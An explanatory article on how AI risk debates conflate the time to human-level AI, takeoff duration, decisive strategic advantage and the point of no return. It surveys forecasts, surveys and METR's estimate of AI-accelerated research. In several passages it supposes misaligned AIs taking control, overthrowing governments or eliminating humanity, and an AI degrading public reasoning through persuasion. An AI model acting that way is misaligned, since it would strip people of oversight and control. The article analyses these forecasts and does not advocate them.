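# Conflated timescales in AI risk debates: time to human-level AI, takeoff, decisive advantage and irreversibility

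## Which durations do AI risk debates mix up?

Debates about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) often mix up four durations: how long until AI matches people at most cognitive work, how long it then takes to go far beyond them, how long until some company, state or AI system is strong enough to impose its will on everyone else, and how long until it is too late to change the outcome. Researchers and commentators disagree about each of these. People also use the same few words for all of them ("timelines", "takeoff", "takeover", "soon"), so two people can argue about a date while thinking of different events. They can also agree on a date and expect quite different futures.

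Even people who know the subject well mix up these durations. On 27 November 2026, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted Daniel Kokotajlo, an author at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel began by saying that Kokotajlo believes AI "is likely to kill us all within the next few years" and that Erdil does not. Kokotajlo immediately rejected this summary. He thinks that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, within a couple of years people will probably lose control and misaligned AIs (systems with aims their makers did not intend) will be "running the show", but he does not think that everyone will probably be dead by then.

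That correction changes the event from death to loss of control and restores a condition that Patel had dropped. Someone who expects the companies to slow down could accept Kokotajlo's claim and still expect humans to be in charge in 2030.

Erdil thought the real difference was in how strongly each of them believes in a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AIs make AI research so much more efficient, on a fixed stock of computing hardware, that perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil gave the loop a 10–20% chance over the next three years and said that Kokotajlo gives it over 50%. Patel then asked Kokotajlo why he thinks "extreme superintelligence" is so likely within a few years when Erdil puts it at 10–20%, but Erdil had given that probability for the feedback loop, not for the superintelligence it might produce. In his written introduction, Patel attributes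 similar probabilities, around 20% for Erdil and above 50% for Kokotajlo, to a third event, an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. That window is about 25 months, nearly a year shorter than the one Erdil used.

None of this did much harm in the conversation itself. If the loop runs as Erdil described it, the events happen close together, and Patel reports that his guests agreed on more than he had expected. Two other numbers in the introduction are easier to misuse. Patel writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, and that Erdil's median for full automation (the date by which he thinks it as likely as not) is 2040. Full automation, presumably of work in general, is a different event from superintelligence, so the thirteen-year gap is not a disagreement about when one event will happen. A median of 2040 is also consistent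 with a 10–20% chance of a software explosion by late 2029.

Patel also states Kokotajlo's view a little more strongly than Kokotajlo did. On the recording, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI *research* is slightly more likely than not in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), he and his coauthors similarly expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

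The end event can also change as one writer passes a forecast on to the next. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised the view of Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, that absent any slowdown there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year". Eleven days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, opened his commentary with a "meaningful risk of AI taking over within even the next 6-12 months". Patel's sentence describes a capability, while Mowshowitz's describes an actual takeover. An AI able to overthrow a government might still obey its makers or not want to try. Mowshowitz prints Patel's sentence just below his own, and Christiano may well hold both views, so this is not a misquotation. But a hurried reader could easily combine the two into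 "a 1 in 3 chance of takeover within a year", which neither of them wrote.

### The events and the durations between them

Six events recur in these arguments. *Human-level AI* is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The term is imprecise until a forecaster specifies which tasks, at what cost and in what setting. In *My AI Opinions*, for instance, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) uses it to mean AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for roughly the same thing. *Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

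A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in power large enough for one actor, human or AI, to impose its will on everyone else. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, sets the threshold at "complete world domination". What meets that threshold depends on the actor's situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The *point of no return* is the time after which people can no longer significantly change whether the outcome is good or bad. *Visible takeover* comes when AIs are plainly in charge, giving people orders and monopolising force. *Extinction* is the death of every human being.

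A duration runs from one event to another, so a forecaster has to name both. The *time to human-level AI* runs from today to a stated human-level milestone. *Takeoff duration* runs from that milestone to a much more powerful one, classically superintelligence. The other two main durations end at decisive strategic advantage and at the point of no return, and writers measure them from different starting points. Some count from today, but Alexander counts the time to the point of no return from the arrival of AGI, so anyone who counts his ten-year median from 2026 will misread it. A further duration, the *diffusion gap*, is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing much of that work in practice. It is often included in the others without being named.

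"Timelines" usually means the time to human-level AI, but not always. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that even people relatively sceptical of existential risk now often expect AGI within five or ten years. She suspects that many of them also expect AI to take very long to transform the physical world. She therefore calls the remaining disagreement about risk "secretly still mostly about timelines", by which she means the period after AGI that others would call takeoff. Mowshowitz writes that people now typically use the word for the time until some form of superintelligence. The same person could therefore give at least three different answers to "what are your timelines?", depending on which duration they think is meant.

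The six events need not all happen, or happen in the order the most familiar story gives. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* describes a world where the point of no return comes before human-level AI. AI there is good at persuasion and not much else, yet it has damaged public reasoning so badly that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Alexander expects AI to surpass the top human geniuses before human-range AI has finished spreading through the economy, because his median is four years for the first gap and ten for the diffusion gap. Extinction does not require a decisive strategic advantage either, since an AI could destroy both humanity and itself without ever dominating anything.

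Some of the events may also never happen. A group of people could use AI to gain a decisive advantage and keep it, in which case no AI takes over. Humanity could pass the point of no return and do well afterwards. Alexander defines this point as the time when humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the effort that companies now put into safety, he puts the chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate humanity at 20%. His forecast for that point is therefore not a forecast of doom, which he thinks probably won't follow.

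### Six meanings of "time until"

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote his own list in *Quickly, There's No Time* during the same weeks, after a run of new forecasts had led many people to compare dates. He remarks, "Different people are talking about different things", and names six events that "time until" can refer to. These only partly match the durations above.

| Time until… | Where it falls among the durations |
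|---|---|
| someone develops an AI system with particular capabilities | The time to human-level AI, or to superintelligence, depending on the capabilities |
| AI has some impact in the physical world | Depends on the diffusion gap as well as on capabilities |
| human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change how things play out | The time to the point of no return |
| AI has taken over AI research and humans are functionally out of the loop | Usually a stage within takeoff |
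| AIs are clearly in charge | The time to visible takeover, which a decisive strategic advantage would make possible |
| every human being is dead | None of the four main durations |

All six run from today, so they leave out takeoff, which runs from one future event to another. Subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong length for takeoff. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely. In the first, human-level AI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2038; in the second, the dates are 2031 and 2032; in the third, 2040 and 2041. The median dates are 2031 for human-level AI and 2038 for superintelligence, seven years apart. But takeoff lasts one year in two of the three scenarios, so the median takeoff is one year. To show how long they expect a gap to last, forecasters have to forecast the gap itself, as Alexander does.

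Mowshowitz admits that most of the events he describes don't happen at an exact moment, though death does. He doesn't expect AI to start improving itself at a particular minute, and he expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course. He still finds it useful to treat such events as points in time. For most purposes he is right, provided the forecaster says how much of the change has to have happened by then.

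His usage is looser than his list. Earlier in the same post, he writes that there is a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, and he counts an AI that can fully automate AI research as superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues treat that ability as a separate milestone from AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, so "superintelligence" refers to different levels of ability in the two forecasts.

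### Two people who agree about 2031

Two people, Ana and Ben, could both expect human-level AI in 2031, the year in Alexander's most likely scenario, and still disagree about everything that happens afterward.

| Event | Ana expects it in | Ben expects it in |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2031 | 2031 |
| Superintelligence | 2032 | 2041 |
| Point of no return | 2034 | 2081 |
| Decisive strategic advantage | 2035 | never |
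| Visible takeover | 2037 | never |
| Extinction | 2040 | never |

Ben thinks power will stay spread among many AIs and their owners. He expects a point of no return by 2081, when AIs will run so much of the world that nobody could reverse course, but he thinks they will treat people well.

Ana and Ben both say 2031 when asked for their timelines, so they seem to agree. But when asked how long people have left to affect the outcome, Ana says about eight years and Ben says about 55. Ben might complain that Ana's timelines are absurdly short, and Ana could correctly reply that they are the same as his. Their shared date will help them very little in discussing whether a student should start a long degree or whether a government can wait for better evidence.

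Neither column is extreme in the rows for superintelligence and the point of no return, because both take those dates from the range of a single forecaster, Alexander. He gives a 25% chance that AI will take less than one year to go from doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs to being obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. For the gap between AGI and the point of no return, his 25% and 75% figures are three years and fifty years. The last three rows are invented. One careful person can therefore think both Ana's and Ben's dates quite possible, which is a good reason not to treat a shared date for human-level AI as agreement about risk.

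### Restating a dispute

A reader can check whether two people like Ana and Ben disagree by restating each side's claim without the words that caused the confusion. Each restatement should give the start event, the end event, any condition attached to the claim and, where there is a probability, the date by which the event has to happen. The two people disagree if the restated claims can't both be true.

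The idea is much older than the debate about AI. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes his leading example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, always facing him, and people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. Once the parties see this, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of an expression in it. Many disputes about AI arise only partly from such a disagreement, so clearing up the words can leave a smaller or different dispute, which Chalmers also counts as progress.

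Patel's opening summary and Kokotajlo's reply turn out to be different claims once their end events and conditions are spelled out. Patel described everyone dying, with no condition attached, while Kokotajlo described a loss of control that happens only if the companies do not slow down. Both claims could be true, and Kokotajlo's objection was simply that he holds the second and not the first. Kokotajlo and Erdil, however, still disagree when they forecast the same event over the same period. Erdil puts the chance of the software feedback loop, as he described it, at 10–20% in the three years from November 2026, and he says Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. They disagree about more than wording, but their views are much closer than "2027" and "2040" had made them look, and Patel reports that both men regard the difference as not huge.

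In an older exchange, *AI Timelines* (2023), some of the same people forecast a single event. Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated the year in which AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred "a weaker endpoint", but she granted that a common question mostly resolved that difference. They still disagreed about the substance. Kokotajlo expected training such a system to take considerably less computing power than Cotra expected. Erdil doubted that forecasting models based on computing power captured everything that mattered, and he generally distrusted arguments with wild conclusions.

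Forecasts that one person makes in different years can also end at different events. Erdil's forty years pointed to about 2063 for the ability to do remote jobs, while his current median of 2040 is for full automation. If full automation includes physical work, as the phrase suggests, it should come later than the ability to do remote jobs, so Erdil has shortened his forecast by more than the 23 years between the two dates.

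## How long until AI is human-level, and by which definition?

Even when forecasters discuss only the time to human-level AI, they have to decide what the AI must be able to do, and that decision can move the date by decades.

The broadest definitions in regular use come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions are about feasibility, so machines that no employer has yet adopted would still count.

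Other forecasters ask about AGI, sometimes using terms such as "strong AGI", which suggests a demanding standard, or "weakly general AI", which suggests an easier one. Neither term specifies which tasks matter. In 2020, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast that weakly general AI would arrive in 2041. In the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), he was no longer sure what date he had then expected for AGI, but thought it was probably later than 2041. The project has mostly dropped the term "AGI", and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones instead. The last three rows below are the milestones its forecasts use most.

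| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes, if "every task" is meant literally |
| Full automation of labour | People could build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply | Yes |
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | No |
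| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI can match or beat the top human experts at almost any cognitive task | No |

These definitions can't be ranked on a single scale. One task that AI hasn't mastered, such as wiring an old house, is enough to delay high-level machine intelligence. TED-AI allows a few exceptions and ignores manual work, but compares the AI with top experts instead of ordinary workers. An Automated Coder could arrive while AI is still poor at most other jobs.

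The narrower definitions are also somewhat ambiguous. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The first description is easier to meet, because a firm could presumably automate its office work with AI only as good as its typical employees.

### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys

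In autumn 2023, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading AI venues to forecast the field's progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

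The 1,714 people who answered the question about tasks gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered the question about occupations gave full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. Earlier rounds of the survey produced a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which 352 researchers (21% of those contacted) responded and put full automation of labour 122 years away.

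| Survey round | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation. Yet the researchers as a group put full automation 69 years later. AI Impacts put different versions of its questions to different random groups, so this inconsistency could arise without any researcher contradicting themselves.

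Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. They may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Only the tasks question asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Only the people asked about occupations had to first consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

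If either of the first two explanations is right, the two groups were forecasting different events, and in the second case one of the answers included the diffusion gap. If the third is right, they were forecasting under different conditions. Only the last would make the gap between their forecasts a pure framing effect, in which people give different dates for the same event because the question led them to think about it differently. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, though one result hints that the first is wrong. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences. If they had mainly doubted robots' dexterity, they would probably have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing.

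The forecasts also depended on how the survey asked about probability. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first method gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second within 34. That 17-year gap and the 69-year gap between the forecasts for the two wordings of the milestone, 2047 and 2116, are both larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement is still informative because it compares answers to the same question. But anyone who quotes 2047 as the date by which researchers expect human-level AI is relying on one wording of the milestone and an average of the two methods, when the other wording in the same survey gave 2116.

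The early part of the distribution depends less on the definition. Respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of machines doing every occupation by 2037, dates only ten years apart. These figures are more useful to a government that wants to prepare for an early arrival.

The survey also asked what would follow high-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of it, and a 60% chance within thirty. The figures for a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress were 20% and 80%. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, even though the expected arrival date of high-level machine intelligence had moved. Revising one estimate but not the other is sensible if when it arrives and how quickly these changes follow are separate questions.

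These forecasts date from 2023 and predate three years of progress, although AI Impacts reanalysed the data in December 2024 and published answers to questions about its methods in October 2025. A more recent panel has already been too cautious on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems.

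A higher benchmark score than someone forecast need not move their date for human-level AI very far. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out, people can have long timelines because they expect slow gains on benchmarks, or because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Only those who expected slow gains have to revise their timelines much.

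### The AI Futures Project's dates, milestone by milestone

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts often enough for readers to track the same people's forecasts over time. The milestones it forecasts also change, so a list of years without labels is misleading. These are Daniel Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, each labeled with its milestone.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
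|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (for Kokotajlo, the intelligence explosion) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The dates moved later during 2025 mostly because the forecasters rebuilt their model, which they say changed their views more than new evidence did. *AI 2027* had used a milestone called the superhuman coder, somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. With Lifland's middle estimates for every input, the new model put that milestone up to five years later than the old one had. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. It attributes about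 one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs.

In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons. The first is faster growth in the time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. The second is that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. The definition of an Automated Coder stayed the same, but the dates moved earlier partly because he accepted weaker evidence that AI had met it.

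By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* sets out a simple version in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months, a figure they derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date six months earlier, to November 2027.

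The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. From that update on, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that it had not made clear whether its earlier dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its authors had assumed no slowdown.

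In November the main milestone changed again, from AC to SAR, which is harder to reach. In August Kokotajlo had given SAR only even odds of arriving before 2029, so his new forecast of 2027 moved it about a year or more earlier in three months. A reader who compared only the headline dates, "November 2027" in August and "2027" in November, could miss that change.

The project's history of its "AGI medians" mixes milestones too. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 is a 50% chance of the *point of no return* by 2030. The November 2023 entry is his median for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, and the April 2025 entry refers to the intelligence explosion. Lifland quotes each statement, so a careful reader can spot the changes, but the graph shows one continuous line.

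### The estimate behind the November forecast

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason for their new dates is a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team examined computing power, staffing, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range for the speed-up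 as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, its effect on the researchers themselves must be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes progress to more computing power and better software. If AI is responsible for the whole speed-up, and computing power grows no faster than before, then all of the speed-up must come from software. Software progress must then be three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software used to contribute two thirds.

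Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her guess to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study, and she calls her figure very uncertain.

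The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Applying METR's 80% to 1.4 would attribute a speed-up of about 1.3 to AI, compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. The case for a doubling rests largely on evidence that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Their estimate of a doubling still deserves some weight because they saw that evidence.

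The result was also unlikely under the forecasters' own model. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters mostly took this as a reason to doubt the model rather than the measurement, and then tried several methods. Simple extrapolations put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data about Anthropic, either from METR or from the company and its staff.

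Turning a rate of progress into a date also requires an estimate of how much progress remains. At double speed, four years of progress would take two years, and twenty years of progress would take ten. METR's estimate concerns the speed, while the remaining progress to SAR depends on how well AI can choose and interpret experiments, a skill AI researchers call research taste. Someone could accept all of METR's findings and still expect SAR in the 2030s if they think AI has further to go in research taste or that the acceleration will hit limits.

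One milestone in Anthropic's safety policy depends only on the speed of progress. The company reaches it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A company can reach such a threshold before it has an AI that meets any of the above definitions of human-level.

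### From forecasts to headlines

When the forecast dates moved later, several newspapers reported this as a delay to the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says in its opening sentence that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and that he expected AI to take longer to code autonomously and so speed up its own development. The revised forecast was for autonomous coding. Humanity's destruction comes several events later in one ending of *AI 2027*, and a delay in autonomous coding does not determine when that destruction would happen or how likely it is.

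The Guardian used almost the same headline, and the business magazine Inc. reported that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project responded to these and similar articles by listing three kinds of error. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old *modal* year, the single year the authors had thought most likely, with a median from the new model. And some attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs.

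Confusing the mode with the median made the change look larger than it was. Forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median later than the mode. When *AI 2027* came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year but that his median had already slipped to 2028. Other team members' medians ranged from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. The forecasters concede that they were partly to blame, because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently.

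Their list leaves out the switch from coding to destruction, arguably the worst of the errors. A reader could correct the other three and still believe that Kokotajlo had forecast a date for human extinction. The authors wrote to the publications. According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any errors.

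The headlines of November 2026 are closer to the forecasts. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for the defence news site Defense One that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Taken literally, that fairly describes what some experts think. Cotra's subtitle said that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if acceleration compounds*. But the main probabilities that Lifland and colleagues published nine days before Croxton's article are for SAR and TED-AI, not superintelligence. Under the project's definition, superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice the margin between them and the median professional, so TED-AI could arrive in 2027 and superintelligence later, after a delay that depends on the speed of takeoff.

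METR's estimate also lost a qualification in news coverage. According to the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary omits the restriction to well-defined tasks, which matters to anyone who wants to know when AI will do a whole job.

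### Is human-level AI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), arguing that there is no threshold of capability at which AI would suddenly transform the economy or become dangerous. Unlike the first nuclear explosion, the arrival of AGI, on most definitions, would not be unmistakable. Nor would it have immediate consequences, because its effects would depend on how businesses and governments slowly put it to use. If that is right, people could know exactly when AGI will arrive and still know little about when their lives will change.

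This objection is strong against forecasts of AGI in general, but weaker against milestones that depend on what an employer would choose, such as AC and SAR. A company deciding whether to give up its human engineers or its AI has to weigh cost, reliability and the messy parts of the job that benchmarks leave out. These milestones therefore include some of the practical obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor accuse others of ignoring. They also concern companies that are the first to use the AI they develop. If AI systems were worth more to such a company than the best human researchers, its AI research would probably speed up at once, even if hospitals and law firms were slow to adopt AI.

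The choice is hypothetical, however, because no company has to pick between all its engineers and all its AI. A sensible one will keep both for as long as both are useful, so nobody may notice when the preference flips. Outsiders would find it even harder to tell. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises this problem for a prediction by Anthropic, noting that the public could be late to learn whether it came true if the company does not quickly release its most powerful AIs. Faster research is also only the first consequence of SAR. The date SAR arrives does not determine whether that research leads within months to AI far beyond human ability or runs short of computing power and ideas.

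## What does a "fast" or "slow" takeoff measure?

Takeoff, the period from a human-level milestone to much more powerful AI, might last days or decades. Many writers care whether it will be fast or slow, because a slow takeoff seems to leave more time to notice problems and fix them. But they disagree on what to measure, so the same future can be fast by one measure and slow by another. Some measure how long AI's abilities take to rise, some look at how quickly the world economy speeds up, and others ask whether progress departs from its past trend.

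The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His takeoff starts with a system at roughly human level and ends with one whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AI Impacts considers these categories broadly in line with common usage, but usage has since changed. For Bostrom, takeoffs of eight months and eight years are both moderate, as are most of the takeoffs forecasters now debate. His end point is also more demanding than the usual definition of superintelligence, which compares AI with the best individual humans.

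Clock time may also be the wrong measure of takeoff. People want a long takeoff because they hope to use the time to make AI safe, but the amount of work they can do in a week may change. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an essay that grew out of a 2019 summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a scenario in which automation makes every computer scientist 100 times as effective. A three-day takeoff would then allow as much work as 300 days do now. The essay therefore proposes measuring takeoff by how much work people can do on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) before superintelligence arrives. One commenter correctly objected that nobody knows how much work alignment needs, but nobody knows how many years it needs either.

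Paul Christiano's 2018 definition is based on world economic output. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

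Christiano chose a ratio of four to one because he thought no plausible historical case had violated it. AI Impacts then checked one set of estimates of past output and found two exceptions between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, roughly when farming began. Christiano conceded the point, though he distrusted the numbers. The estimates for that period are mostly guesses about population multiplied by a nearly constant income per person.

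His definition is also of little use to someone who thinks output will never double within a year. On this "no takeoff" view, growth might never exceed about 30% a year, even with superintelligent computers.

Tobias Baumann, who writes about the long-term risks of AI, would instead track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. This avoids having to decide when AI is "human-level", which is hard if AI surpasses people in some fields long before others. He also allows for measuring takeoff in "economic time", which adjusts for how fast the economy is growing, or "political time", which adjusts for how fast society is changing.

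Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a break from past trends by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. If scores on a test had been rising by three points a year and a new system added thirty at once, that would be a ten-year jump. Takeoff is *continuous* if AI develops roughly as past progress would have led people to expect.

Smooth progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of Mount Everest, whose face is steep but continuous, since points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height. A takeoff can also be long but happen in sudden jumps. If AI reached human level in 2030, leapt ahead after a discovery in 2045 and became superintelligent after another in 2060, the takeoff would last thirty years even if each leap took only a week.

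Whether progress is smooth also depends on which trend people extrapolate. Someone in 1800 who projected the previous century's technological progress forward would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a chart of British output over the centuries in which the Industrial Revolution doesn't stand out from a smooth exponential curve.

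### A slow takeoff that lasts five years

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that if output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, there probably won't be the long, visible boom that people may picture. It discusses a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. The numbers below assume that each year human output grows by 3% and AI output triples.

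| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101.4 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 12.6 | 118.7 | 11% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 37.8 | 147.1 | 24% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 113.4 | 226 | 54% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 340.2 | 456.1 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles between years 0 and 4, and then doubles again in a single year, so Christiano would call this takeoff slow. Most people would not, because AI goes from about 1% of the economy to about 75% in five years. At the end of year 2, the world economy's annual growth is 11%, which is extraordinary for the world but not for a single country, as China managed similar rates for years. A government that waited for that signal would have only about two years before the first one-year doubling began.

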